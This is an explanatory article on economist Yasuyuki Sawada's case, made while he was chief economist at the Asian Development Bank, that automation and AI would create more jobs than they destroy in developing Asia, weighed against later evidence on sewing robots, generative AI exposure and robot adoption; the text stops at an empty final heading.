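# Yasuyuki Sawada on whether automation and AI destroy or create jobs in Asia

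## Sawada's position at the ADB and the debate he joined

Yasuyuki Sawada is a Japanese development economist who served as chief economist of the Asian Development Bank (ADB) from March 2017 to August 2021. In speeches, interviews and op-eds, mostly from 2018 and early 2019, he argued that automation and artificial intelligence would create more jobs in developing Asia than they destroyed, though he thought low-skilled workers could still lose out. In its 2018 forecasts, the bank used "developing Asia" to mean 45 economies in Asia and the Pacific, including China, India and Indonesia.

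Sawada came to the ADB from the University of Tokyo and has since returned there as a professor. His web page lists his fields as development economics, field experiments, the economics of disasters and the Asian economies, but not automation. Just before he took office, he gave a farewell seminar at JICA, Japan's aid agency. JICA's *Visiting Fellow Yasuyuki Sawada Talks about Changes in and Issues of Development* (2017) lists his subjects as irrigation in Sri Lanka, schools in Burkina Faso, a health handbook for mothers in Palestine and the growth of Bangladesh. He seems to have started working on robots and jobs only when he took the post.

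When the ADB appointed Sawada chief economist, the Daily Mirror (2016) of Sri Lanka reported that he would speak for the bank on economic issues and head its research department, which produces the *Asian Development Outlook*, the bank's main economic report. In *アジア開発銀行（ADB）チーフエコノミストとしての4年間* ("Four Years as Chief Economist of the ADB"), he later showed a Japanese finance ministry audience his job description, which includes acting as chief spokesperson and keeping the bank's board informed of new policy problems. So in 2018 he was presenting his own department's report as the bank's official spokesperson.

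### The bank and its outlook

The Asian Development Bank (ADB), founded in 1966 and based in Manila, is owned by governments. Its *Asian Development Outlook 2018 Highlights* (2018) lists 67 members, 48 of them from Asia and the Pacific. The bank makes loans and grants, takes equity stakes, provides guarantees and technical help, and advises governments on policy. Ministers from the member countries sit on its board of governors. According to the slides Sawada showed at the finance ministry, the bank signed $31.6 billion of business in 2020, with the largest shares going to India, the Philippines and Indonesia.

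The outlook binds nobody, but it carries weight largely because its readers include finance ministries that own the bank and borrow from it, and that also use the document for its growth forecasts. Each edition has a theme chapter. The theme was the middle-income trap in 2017, "How Technology Affects Jobs" in 2018 and disasters in 2019. The 2018 chapter came out in April, about three weeks before the bank's annual meeting, which had rapid technological change as one of its central themes. Business Recorder's *ADB seminar considers challenge of technological change, globalization, and jobs in Asia* lists the panel at a seminar the bank held on the subject: the finance ministers of Indonesia and the Philippines, Japan's deputy prime minister, and Fiji's attorney-general, who was also its economy minister. The panel is good evidence that governments were listening, though it doesn't show whether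 they acted on the advice.

### The fears of the time

The number behind much of the alarm came from the United States. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation in the coming decades. They worked with whole occupations, 702 of them. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers they first marked 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on those 70, using nine measures of what an occupation demands of the people in it, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave every occupation a probability of automation between 0 and 1, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 0.7 high risk. The headline figure is then a simple ratio:

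share at high risk = workers in occupations scoring above 0.7 ÷ all workers

This method counts either all of an occupation's workers as at high risk or none of them. An occupation with a million workers adds a million to the total if its score is 0.71 and nobody if its score is 0.69. The score measures what machines could technically do and leaves out wages, the price of the machine and demand for the product. The 47% figure was therefore not a forecast of unemployment, though people often took it for one.

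In 2016 the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) applied the same approach to Southeast Asia. It found that 56% of employment in Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam was "at high risk of displacement due to technology over the next decade or two", as quoted in *To resist the robots, invest in people* by Groff, then a vice president of the ADB. The figure for Vietnam alone was 70%. Using one country's occupation scores in another also assumes that a garment worker or street sweeper in Vietnam does much the same tasks as an American with the same job title. Groff doubted this, arguing that street sweepers in poor countries work with less machinery and for lower pay, which arguably makes them less exposed.

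The main rival to the 47% estimate came from a 2016 study for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. It examined the tasks people do in each occupation and found only 9% of jobs at risk on average across 21 member countries. The gap between the two figures comes mostly from this difference in method, and has little to do with how capable anyone thought machines would become. If most jobs mix tasks that a machine can do with tasks that it can't, counting whole occupations gives a far higher figure than examining the tasks within them. Groff reported a similar fall for Vietnam, from 70% to 15%, once the estimate allowed for the country's large informal economy.

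Press coverage remained alarmed. A World Bank brief on the future of work collected examples, including a warning in China's *Global Times* that people ruled by robots might have to beg for food. In Asia the worry centred on particular industries. In *Don't fear the disrupter*, Garton (2018) asked whether artificial intelligence would replace business process outsourcing (call centres, data processing and other office work for foreign clients) in India and the Philippines, and whether robots would replace textile workers in Bangladesh. Clothing and footwear firms were already experimenting with fully automated production. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) later found that new technology had on balance raised employment in East Asia and the Pacific, though the longer of the ILO's two horizons does not end until 2036.

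### Tasks and displacement

The ADB's economists sided with those who count tasks. They classified tasks as routine or non-routine, and as mainly manual or mental. Routine tasks follow fixed steps, while non-routine tasks call for judgement, dealing with people, or adjusting to surroundings that keep changing. The examples below come from the ADB and Garton.

| | Manual | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
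| Routine | Soldering parts onto a circuit board | Counting and dispensing cash in a bank |
| Non-routine | Cooking, cutting hair | Research, managing people |

Automation mostly affects work in the top row, which can include both factory and office jobs. A bank clerk's work may be as routine as a solderer's, and a cook with little schooling may be safer from automation than either.

The bank based this scheme on 2011 work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. In slides for a talk in April 2018, Sawada (2018) used the scheme together with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, under a heading stating that new technologies often automate particular tasks and not the whole job. He therefore accepted their scores as a guide to which kinds of work machines could take over, but disputed what they implied for the number of jobs.

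Displacement is the loss of work when a machine or program takes over tasks that people did. It is a gross figure that doesn't subtract new jobs, so a country can have a great deal of displacement and rising employment in the same year if other work grows faster. The two sides of the debate were often discussing different quantities. The ILO's 56% refers to jobs exposed to displacement, while Sawada's claim was about the balance after new jobs are added.

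### His statements by date

His known statements on technology and jobs begin with the 2018 outlook.

- April 2018: a signed statement at the front of the outlook's highlights, and comments on its launch in OpenGov Asia.
- 12 April 2018: an interview, partly about sewing robots, with the *Nikkei Asian Review*, by Coleman (2018), in *Automation not a threat to Asian workers, says ADB*.
- 23 April 2018: a lecture in New York, summarised in Columbia University's *Dr. Sawada spoke on the 2018 economic forecast for Asia* (2018).
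- 27 April 2018: a talk at an ADB conference on technology and inclusion, Sawada (2018), in *Asian Development Outlook 2018 Report on How Technology Affects Jobs*.
- A Friday in 2018, probably also 27 April: remarks on routine jobs at a forum in Pasig City, in GMA News' *Routine jobs at risk of displacement by automation, says ADB*.
- 4 May 2018: a presentation at the bank's annual meeting, in The News International's *ADB advises policies to harness tech for better economic growth*.
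- 4 May 2018: remarks on Myanmar's labour market, in The Myanmar Times' *ADB not worried about impact of technology on Myanmar jobs*.
- Apparently the same day: a press briefing on retraining, from the Philippine News Agency.
- 2018, month uncertain: quotations in Garton's article for the finance magazine *IFR*.
- 19 September 2018: a talk at a policy conference in the Philippines, Sawada (2018), in *Asian Development Outlook 2018*, with a write-up by the host, the Philippine Institute for Development Studies.
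- 10 January 2019: an op-ed on education and labour law in the *Jakarta Post*, Sawada (2019), in *Asia must prepare today for tomorrow's jobs*, which a Pakistani newspaper reprinted nine days later.
- 2019: a journal article, "Infrastructure investments, technologies and jobs in Asia", which Sawada includes in his list of publications.
- November 2019: a statement on ageing and technology, in Dawn's *Technology can make ageing a 'silver dividend' for Asian economies*, and a Tokyo seminar on the same report at RIETI (2019), a Japanese research institute.
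- By March 2020: an introduction to that report at a conference of the East-West Center (2020).
- 10 February 2021: remarks on growth in the digital sector, in The Vibes' *Asia-Pacific to see 65 mil jobs a year thanks to digital tech* (2021).
- 2021: a webinar on digital platforms, again with the Philippine Institute for Development Studies.
- December 2021, four months after he left the bank: the finance ministry seminar, where he repeated the 2018 case for optimism and added a point about ageing.

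### Who wrote what

Three items here are firmly Sawada's own: the op-ed and the 2019 journal article, of which he is the only named author, and the short statement he signed in the highlights. In that statement he already gave both halves of his position, writing that new technologies displace jobs but "also unleash countervailing forces that generate more jobs", and that "some workers may be left behind".

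Sawada's quoted remarks are only as reliable as the reporter's transcription. For example, GMA News quotes him as saying "we have a prayer/hypothesis" about routine jobs, but he almost certainly said "prior", the statistical term for a belief held before looking at the data.

The outlook is harder to attribute to Sawada. The Asian Development Bank's biography of him credits him with leading the production of its flagship reports, so it is fair to attribute the chapter's argument to him, but not its exact wording. The best-known sentence, "The anxiety over automation is overblown", often appears with his name because it is in the Nikkei interview, but Coleman attributes it to the report. Sawada's own comments to Coleman about automation were much narrower and concerned the cost of sewing robots.

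Several other pieces could be mistaken for Sawada's but are by his colleagues. Stephen Groff, a vice-president of the bank, wrote *To resist the robots, invest in people*. Van Wees, another vice-president, wrote *The future of work in developing Asia*, a similar article on trade, technology and labour markets. Rana Hasan, a division director who had worked on the same chapter, presented it in a talk on 3 May 2018, *How Technology Affects Jobs* (Hasan, 2018). James Villafuerte, an economist at the bank, said that technology "on a net basis" creates more jobs, a remark the Philippine Institute for Development Studies reported from the discussion of digital platforms.

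It is unclear who wrote the Asian Development Bank's *Will automation create jobs, or destroy them?*, a blog post of 19 April 2018 that survives in a copy without a byline on a Philippine trade union website. Its phrase "cautious optimism" would fit Sawada's views, but that is not enough to attribute the post to him.

Sawada's four reasons for optimism were the bank's shared position, and agreement among its officials adds nothing to the evidence for them. The bank's president, Takehiko Nakao, gave the same four reasons in his opening address to the May 2018 meeting, as The Myanmar Times reported. In London, the deputy chief economist, Juzhong Zhuang, told an audience at Asia House that there were "compelling reasons for optimism", nearly the wording of Sawada's slide.

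## Why he expected most jobs to survive automation

Sawada's slides from an April 2018 presentation list four reasons for optimism. Existing jobs may survive because new technology often automates only some of their tasks, and because a machine that can do the work may still cost more than the people doing it now. The other two reasons are that rising demand and new occupations create work elsewhere in the economy after automation.

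### Tasks and whole jobs

The 2018 outlook illustrates the first reason with the bank teller. A teller counts and hands out cash, which is routine, and also deals with customers, which isn't. A cash machine only counts and dispenses cash. According to the Asian Development Bank, cash machines moved tellers towards managing customer relationships rather than replacing them.

This example is weaker than it looks, because counting tasks can show that the occupation of teller will survive but not how many tellers there will be. Suppose that ten tellers each spend 60% of their time on cash, and machines take over all of it, leaving enough work for four people. The bank will keep all ten only if it finds something else for them to do, such as selling loans, or if cheaper banking brings in many more customers. Sawada needed his separate argument about demand to address the number of jobs.

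To estimate how much work could be automated, the bank's economists also looked at 12 economies with 90% of the region's employment. They judged that 40% of manufacturing and service jobs there consisted mostly of routine manual or mental tasks. They expected many of these jobs to remain, because employers would reorganise some of them, as with the tellers, and others would be technically too hard or too expensive to automate. The outlook's highlights don't include an estimate of how many would remain.

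Reorganising work offers these jobs little protection. Little is left of a mostly routine job once a machine takes over the routine part, and someone who solders circuit boards all day has no customer work to move into. Sawada reported in one of his April slides that routine employment tended to fall where robots were in use, and The News International quoted him making the same point at the bank's annual meeting in May. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the cost of machines has to be the main reason to expect the 40% to survive.

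Sawada gave examples of vulnerable and safer jobs in a talk in Manila in September 2018. His host, the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS), reported that he considered only routine jobs to be at risk, including those of assembly line workers, sewing machine operators, accountants and bank tellers. He considered researchers, managers, cooks and hairdressers safer because robots might not be able to do their tasks. There are two examples for each of the four kinds of task in the bank's scheme, which also appears on his slides for the talk.

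Two of the endangered occupations seem to conflict with the rest of his case. The outlook used tellers as its example of people who had kept their jobs, and five months earlier he had told a reporter that sewing robots could not compete with Bangladeshi workers. The most likely explanation is that "at risk" in his Manila talk meant that machines could do most of the tasks, whether or not anyone would buy the machines. He noted in the same talk that the textile industry had barely used robots.

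### Whether the machine pays for itself

In his Nikkei interview with Coleman, Sawada called the automation of sewing "technically feasible, but not necessarily economically feasible", and added: "I think sewing bots cannot really compete with low-wage, capable Bangladeshi workers." The outlook reported more doubt about the technology itself, with most executives of large garment exporters thinking sewing robots unlikely to replace operators within a decade, or by 2028, because the idea was barely feasible even technically.

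The bank's main evidence was a count of where Asia's industrial robots were in 2015.

| Industries | Share of Asia's industrial robots | Share of manufacturing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics and electrical goods; car making | 78% (39% each) | 13.4% |
| Textiles, clothing and leather; food and drink | 1.4% | 31.4% |

Electronics and car making had about 130 times as many robots per worker as the industries in the second row. Robots were concentrated where there were fairly few people to displace. According to the bank, this was because a robot needs more dexterity to stitch cloth than to lift large metal parts, and because pay in clothing and footwear is low.

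It isn't clear from the count whether dexterity or low wages are the bigger obstacle to automation. This matters because one good invention could solve the dexterity problem everywhere within a few years, whereas low wages will stop being an obstacle gradually, country by country, as pay rises.

An employer gains from a machine when

yearly cost of the machine < number of workers it replaces × yearly wage

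In a hypothetical example, a sewing robot does the work of four operators, lasts five years and costs $1,000 a year to run. Its total yearly cost, ignoring interest, is $1,000 plus a fifth of its purchase price.

| | Price of robot | Yearly cost of robot | Yearly wage | Yearly cost of four workers | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $40,000 | $9,000 | $1,500 | $6,000 | Workers |
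| Price of robot halves | $20,000 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $6,000 | Robot |
| Wages rise by two-thirds | $40,000 | $9,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 | Robot |

Smaller changes are enough if both happen together. If robot prices fall by 10% a year and wages rise by 7%, the robot becomes cheaper after three years. Sawada's second reason therefore depends on prices at a particular time and needs checking again as they change. It is also in tension with the rest of his case, because he expected technology to raise productivity and so lead to better-paid jobs, and higher pay makes robots cheaper by comparison.

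### Sewing robots since 2018

His judgement about sewing has held up so far. Around the time of the interview, the chief executive of Crystal Group, one of the largest clothing manufacturers, also said that robots could not match manual labour on cost and quality. Robohub's *Sewing a mechanical future* quotes him on how hard it is for robots to handle soft materials. But the same article reports that a Chinese T-shirt maker had contracted to fit 21 production lines at its Arkansas factory with automated sewing machines called Sewbots.

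In June 2026, Robotics & Automation News (2026) still described the clothing industry as having tried for decades to automate sewing, with limited success. The magazine was interviewing Campbell Myers of CreateMe, an American company that has stopped trying to make robots sew and has them glue the pieces together instead. CreateMe announced its first commercial-grade product, a line of women's underwear, in September 2025 (Textile World, *CreateMe Launches Robotic Apparel Manufacturing Platform And First Commercial-Grade Garments*, 2025). Gluing avoids the stitching problem, but the constant variation in fabrics and designs remains difficult for the robots.

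Cost is also still an obstacle. *Advancing Automation and Robotics* (2025), a paper on the British fashion and textile industry, concludes that robots can already cut, sew, bond and press fabric, but that British firms need financial support to adopt them. The expense is harder to justify in Bangladesh, where wages are a small fraction of Britain's. Humanoid robots might one day do such work without special machinery, but they remain rare. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

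This evidence is news from companies and one rich country's industry, and a recent count of robots in Asian clothing factories would be better. Still, it all points to the economic feasibility argument holding for factory work in 2026, most clearly in clothing. Workers in electronics and car making, where most of the robots already were, never had much protection on these grounds.

CreateMe's plans do expose a gap in the argument as Sawada put it to Nikkei. The company wants to produce in the United States, close to its customers. A Bangladeshi operator could then lose her job without her employer buying a robot, because an American retailer would be choosing between a glued garment made nearby and a sewn one shipped from overseas. The retailer would weigh shipping, tariffs and delivery times as well as her wage. The bank's economists did consider this possibility, but doubted that factories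 would return to rich countries on a large scale, again because of the cost.

### Office work and generative AI

The scheme behind the Manila talk classed research and management as hard to automate because they require judgement. That was reasonable in 2018. Since then, people have begun using generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request) for this kind of work.

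The fullest account for the region is the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), which covers the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The ILO's economists rated each occupation by how many of its tasks generative AI could technically automate or assist with. They found that 22.9% of workers, nearly 80 million people, were in occupations with more than minimal exposure. Only 3.3%, or 11.7 million, were in the most exposed group, and about 67% were in occupations with no exposure. The share with more than minimal exposure ranges from around 21% in Thailand and Vietnam to 28.1% in the Philippines and 42.2% in Singapore. These figures can't be compared with the ILO's 56% from 2016, because that estimate covered all kinds of automation.

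The new ratings confirm part of Sawada's list and contradict the rest. The most exposed group includes typists, payroll clerks and data entry clerks, whose work he would have called routine. The next group includes accountants, whom he named, but also software developers, financial advisers and economists. In several of the countries, this second group is the best paid of all. Manual workers are generally less exposed, but the ILO left industrial robots out of the study, so its ratings can't be used to predict the future of assembly workers or sewing machine operators.

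Exposure alone is compatible with the task argument, because an economist may hand some tasks to a program and keep the rest. A harder test is whether AI can finish a whole piece of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs without supervision, the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

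In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. It also reported scores of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

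The index covers freelance projects rather than whole jobs, and it leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, which is a large part of what managers do. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is serious evidence against the first of Sawada's reasons as it applies to office work. His argument relied on machines taking the routine part of a job and leaving people the part that needs judgement, but these projects contain both. Mazeika and colleagues add that earlier machines were specialised. A calculator took over arithmetic but could not do the work people moved to next, whereas an AI with general mental skills might.

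The cost of automation protects office workers less than it protects sewing machine operators. Employers can use AI without having a robot built, shipped and installed at each workplace, and they can pay for it by the month or by the task. In the invented example above, the robot saves money once operators earn more than $2,250 a year. If an AI service cost $600 a year and did one clerk's work, it would save money at any annual wage above $600. The true threshold would be higher, because checking the AI's output and reorganising the office around it also cost money, but low wages alone are unlikely to stop employers from using it.

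The Remote Labor Index includes a measure of exactly this, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of all projects using the cheapest acceptable method for each ÷ cost of all projects using people)

Autoflation uses the freelancer's price for any project where the AI's work is unacceptable. It was close to zero in 2025, mainly because the agents failed at the work. But prices on an international freelance platform are a poor guide to a clerk's pay in Dhaka, so autoflation doesn't show how quickly AI will undercut office workers there.

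So far the losses have not appeared in Southeast Asia's employment figures. The ILO found that the number of people in exposed occupations grew from 74 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to 80 million in 2025, although growth slowed in the most exposed group. In that group, employment of people under 25 fell markedly in the Philippines and Thailand, but youth unemployment did not rise, and the ILO did not attribute the fall to AI.

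This is more favorable to the task argument than the benchmark scores are, but most employers had hardly begun to use AI. In a survey of 2,560 Singaporean firms in early 2026, 71.5% had not started adopting it and only 3.8% had built it into their core business, though 76.4% of firms with more than 500 employees had adopted it. Singapore is the richest and most exposed country in the group, so adoption is probably lower elsewhere in the region.

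## Why he expected more jobs to be created than lost

Sawada's other two reasons for optimism concern the new work that appears after machines have replaced some workers. To support them, he told Garton that whenever machines had displaced workers in the past, productivity had also risen, and new occupations and better-paid jobs had appeared. The bank's economists wrote in the 2018 outlook that three earlier technological revolutions had each reduced the labour needed for a given output without any increase in structural unemployment, which persists even when the economy is doing well.

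Three revolutions are a small sample, and the long-run record doesn't show how long people waited for the new jobs. The economists also reported recent research suggesting that manufacturing, which had greatly increased employment in Asia, might no longer be able to create jobs. The past is a good guide to future employment only if whatever produced the new jobs still works.

### From higher productivity to more hiring

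In his April 2018 talk Sawada gave the mechanism in brief: technology raises productivity, which lowers production costs, which raises demand. The link to employment is an identity:

jobs = output ÷ output per worker

A machine that raises output per worker reduces the number of jobs unless total output grows at least as fast. For example, a hypothetical factory has 100 workers and sells shirts at $10 each. New machines double what each worker can make, and the owner cuts the price to $7.

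1. Cheaper shirts sell better. If sales rise by 30%, the factory needs 65 workers, compared with 50 if sales had stayed the same.
2. The factory orders 30% more cloth and thread, so its suppliers hire. (If a cloth mill had automated instead, clothing firms would have gained from cheaper cloth.)
3. Customers who used to spend $100 on ten shirts now get 13 for $91, and they spend the other $9 on something else.
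4. The owner and the workers who run the machines earn more, and spend more in other industries.

The factory has still lost 35 jobs. It would have to double its sales to keep all its workers. If it doesn't, the country avoids a net loss of jobs only if the last three steps create at least 35 jobs elsewhere.

Automation sometimes lowers prices and raises demand so much that employment in the industry grows. The 2018 outlook cites work by the economist James Bessen on two examples, American power looms, introduced in 1814, and Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913. Employment in both industries rose for decades. But Bessen's pattern is an inverted U, and employment in American textiles declined after growing for about a century.

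The rising half of the curve is the best reason to think that Sawada's argument fits developing Asia better than rich countries. Garton points out that many Asian workers still couldn't afford washing machines and refrigerators, so a fall in price could attract many first-time buyers. The first step of Sawada's argument mostly fails in rich countries. David Autor and Anna Salomons, whose study of 19 rich countries the bank's economists also used, found that when productivity rose in an industry, employment fell in that industry but rose by more in others.

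The price argument is weaker for clothing, the industry Sawada was asked about most directly. According to the outlook, labour made up only 10–20% of the variable cost of a basic garment in Bangladesh, Cambodia and India. Halving the labour in a shirt would therefore cut its variable cost by only 5–10%, which is unlikely to double sales. The bank's economists found that automation saved more by reducing waste and increasing volume. Even so, most of the extra demand for clothes has to come from higher incomes.

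They made that calculation for India. The Indian clothing market was worth $59 billion in 2015. They assumed that the economy would grow by 7% a year and that each 1% of extra income would raise spending on clothes by 0.8%. The market would then reach $149 billion in 2032, about 2.5 times its size in 2015. They expected this growth to counter the job losses from future automation.

If prices stay the same, a market 2.5 times as large protects employment as long as output per worker rises less than 2.5-fold. The economists also report in the chapter that machines for cutting, spreading and ironing needed only a tenth of the workers, and that a Jacquard loom raised a weaver's daily output sixfold. The larger market can't make up for those changes, but it could protect sewing jobs, though only as long as sewing remains hard to automate.

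### The jobs count for 2005 to 2015

The bank's main evidence on demand came from a structural decomposition, an accounting method that splits a change in employment into parts. Bertulfo, Gentile and de Vries (2019) described the work behind it in *The Employment Effects of Technological Innovation, Consumption, and Participation*. They used input–output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other, to trace a finished product back to everyone who helped to make it, including the weavers and the dye makers. They covered 35 sectors in the same 12 economies that the bank used for its estimate of routine jobs.

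To illustrate the method, suppose that 100 workers make 100 units, and ten years later 110 workers make 220 units, so output per worker has doubled.

- Productivity: making the original 100 units would now take 50 workers, a change of −50.
- Demand: the extra 120 units take another 60 workers, a change of +60.
- Total: +10.

The bank's economists estimated that productivity growth reduced employment by 66% between 2005 and 2015, an average of 101 million jobs a year, while growth in demand increased it by 88%, an average of 134 million jobs a year. Both estimates imply a starting workforce of about 1.5 billion.

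Garton called the 134 million a "net" gain, but it is the gross figure, before subtracting the losses. Subtracting the 101 million jobs lost leaves 33 million, which is still not the net figure. The total change in employment is almost certainly the "11%" and "17 million" that Sawada showed on a slide in April and repeated in his September talk. The outlook describes two further parts of the calculation: shifts in spending between products, and the relocation of tasks from one country to another. Together they must have removed about 16 million jobs a year. The economists found the effect of relocation to be small and mixed, so most of this loss probably came from consumers moving towards products that need fewer workers, as happens when richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food.

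A later version of the exercise, Gentile's *The Employment Effects of Technology, Trade, and Consumption in Global Value Chains* (2022), supports this reading. It extended the analysis to 16 economies and the years 2008 to 2018. The six parts of her estimate add up exactly to her reported total of 7.2%, or 11.4 million jobs a year. The grouping of her results below is approximate.

| | 2005–2015, 12 economies | 2008–2018, 16 economies |
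|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | −66% (−101 million a year) | about −55% (−86 million) |
| Higher demand | +88% (+134 million) | +70% (+110 million) |
| Spending shifts and relocated tasks | about −11% (−16 million) | about −8% (−13 million) |
| Total | +11% (+17 million) | +7.2% (+11.4 million) |

So the net gain was about an eighth of the number in Garton's article. It was still a gain, in both periods.

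### What the count leaves open

These figures are poor evidence for Sawada's claim because the demand part had to be large. If employment and output per worker both grew, output must have grown faster than either, and the method assigns that growth to demand. Employment in poor countries tends to grow with the population anyway, because few people can afford to be out of work. The outlook gives a median adult unemployment rate of 3.0% for the region, and in India 84.7% of jobs outside farming were informal. People who lose their jobs to a machine in such an economy will usually still be counted as employed, perhaps as vegetable sellers. The total therefore rules out mass unemployment but shows little about whether technology created the jobs.

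The method also doesn't separate demand that technology caused from demand that would have grown anyway. The 88% includes the effects of population growth, government spending and China's building boom. Bertulfo and colleagues credited the offsetting jobs to higher domestic consumption, and did not claim that technology had caused the increase. But de Melo (2018), in *Comments motivated by the employment challenge in Sub-Saharan Africa*, told a meeting at the ILO that the decomposition showed a net gain from "technology-induced changes in labor demand". Sawada's argument depends on that claim, but the decomposition doesn't establish it.

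The 66% figure probably overstates the jobs lost to machines. The bank's economists used productivity as a stand-in for technology because innovations are too varied to count one by one. They tried to separate advances within particular industries from countrywide improvements such as better schooling, but the 66% combines the two. It therefore includes the effect of productivity gains that came from better-educated workers rather than from machines.

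The sizes of the two large parts also depend on the order in which the changes are counted. If demand grows first in the example above, making 220 units at the old productivity takes 220 workers, a change of +120, and doubling productivity then removes 110 of them. The total is still +10, but the parts are −110 and +120 instead of −50 and +60. Economists often average the possible orders. The Asian Development Bank describes its 66% as the fall in employment that would have happened if output had not changed. That would mean output per worker nearly tripled in ten years, growing by over 11% a year. These economies were not growing that fast, so it is safer to rely on the total than on either part.

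The decomposition does establish quite well where the demand came from. In Chinese services, domestic demand was associated with a 105% rise in employment and foreign demand with an 8% rise. In Chinese manufacturing, the figures were 68% and 15%, against a 68% fall associated with technology, so domestic demand only just matched the loss. In *Global value chains and employment growth in Asia*, Foster-McGregor used different input–output tables and also found that domestic demand was the main source of employment in every economy he examined.

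The bank's economists found this reassuring about reshoring, the return of production to rich countries. Only 10% of employment in the 12 economies depended, directly or indirectly, on final demand in advanced economies. But China and India dominate that average. Bangladesh gained more than 3 million jobs from garment exports over two decades, and a small exporting country can't count on its own consumers to replace foreign ones.

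The economist Dani Rodrik was much less hopeful about such countries. In *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and the Developing Economies*, he argued that new technologies favour skills, which reduces poor countries' advantage in labour-intensive manufacturing. He thought international supply chains make this worse because they make it harder to substitute unskilled workers for other inputs. He judged that the disadvantages for jobs and trade may already have outweighed the benefits. Both he and Sawada could be right, since Rodrik was writing about developing countries' ability to compete in world markets and Sawada's figures came mostly from large countries producing for their domestic markets. De Melo had a similar worry about Africa, where manufacturing had stagnated and few households were middle class.

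This evidence comes from a decade of very fast growth, when the new technologies were computer-controlled machine tools and ordinary office software. The growth that absorbed displaced workers is not guaranteed to continue. The smaller total for 2008–2018 might be a sign of this, though it covers more countries and a different period.

### New kinds of work

Sawada's fourth and last reason was that new technology creates new occupations. The bank's economists call this the reinstatement effect. People have to program and look after the machines, and whole industries can grow up around an invention, as car repair did around the car. The economists looked for this effect in Asia by comparing successive official lists of occupations and counting the new titles. Slides by Zhuang, the deputy chief economist, give the dates.

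| | Period | Titles on latest list | New titles | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2004–2015 | 3,600 | 120 | 3.3% |
| Malaysia | 1998–2008 | 2,338 | 28 | 1.2% |
| Philippines | 1990–2012 | 3,698 | 42 | 1.1% |

Between 43% and 57% of the new job titles were in information and communication technology. Khatiwada and Veloso, two economists at the bank whose study also covered Vietnam, found that most new titles were for professional or associate professional jobs. India was a partial exception, as many of its new titles were for craft workers, mainly specialised technicians for computer-controlled machines.

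The bank's highlights describe these titles as having emerged in the past ten years, but the Philippine comparison covers 22 years, and the Malaysian one ends in 2008, when app developers barely existed. More importantly, the lists count titles, not workers. "Web designer" is one title whether 500 or 500,000 people hold it, and a list of additions doesn't show which old occupations were shrinking. Statisticians can also be slow to add a title, so the count might be too low. The new titles are good evidence that technology creates new kinds of work, which few people doubted, but very weak evidence that it creates enough jobs to make up for those lost.

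Health care and education provided 15% of jobs in the United States, and finance, property and other business services provided 19%. In the lower- and middle-income Asian economies the bank examined, the shares were 3.5–6.0% and 1.5–6.0%. These sectors therefore have plenty of room to grow in those economies, especially in nursing and teaching. But Americans have more nurses mainly because they are richer and can pay for them, so this is the same argument as the one about demand.

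### What happened where robots arrived

Estimating the effect of technology itself requires comparing places or industries that adopted more of it with similar ones that adopted less. When Sawada spoke, the best such studies covered rich countries and disagreed. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States and found that each additional robot displaced about six workers. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 developed countries and found no fall in total employment, though low- and middle-skilled people worked fewer hours.

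In the outlook's regressions for 2005–2015, robot adoption had no statistically significant relationship with total employment. The estimate in the fullest version was −0.66 with a standard error of 0.61, which is compatible with a fair-sized loss or a small gain, so it doesn't establish that robots had no effect. The fall in routine employment that Sawada had reported was only about a third as large in developing countries as in developed ones.

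Better evidence for Asia came seven years later, when the World Bank estimated in *Future Jobs* how robots affected formal workers (those with regular, registered jobs) in five Southeast Asian countries between 2018 and 2022.

| | Jobs | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled formal workers | +2 million | +4.3% |
| Low-skilled formal workers | −1.4 million | −3.3% |

That is a net gain of 600,000, or about 0.7% of the roughly 89 million formal workers these percentages imply. Its economists also estimated the effects of robots by district in Vietnam for 2014 to 2020, with separate estimates for wages, informal work and different age groups. When it announced the study, the World Bank (2025) gave the 2 million and 1.4 million figures without mentioning that they covered formal workers in only five countries. It also said that lower-skilled and older workers had moved into informal jobs.

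This estimate is the strongest support so far for Sawada's claim that more jobs would be created than lost. It concerns robots specifically rather than productivity in general, covers years after he spoke, and shows a gain in jobs, as he expected. However, the gain is small, and it doesn't confirm his account of where the jobs would come from. The World Bank's economists attribute it to factories expanding production for global markets, whereas in the ADB's decomposition most of the job gains came from domestic consumers. The difference matters for the region because Vietnamese factories that use robots to win orders may take some of those orders from factories in other Asian countries, and an estimate for Vietnam would not include the jobs lost there.

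The gain may also be temporary. Worldwide, manufacturing's share of employment rises in the early stages of robot adoption and then falls, much like Bessen's inverted U. Developing countries in East Asia and the Pacific have so far avoided the fall, but they started using robots later than rich countries did.

### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

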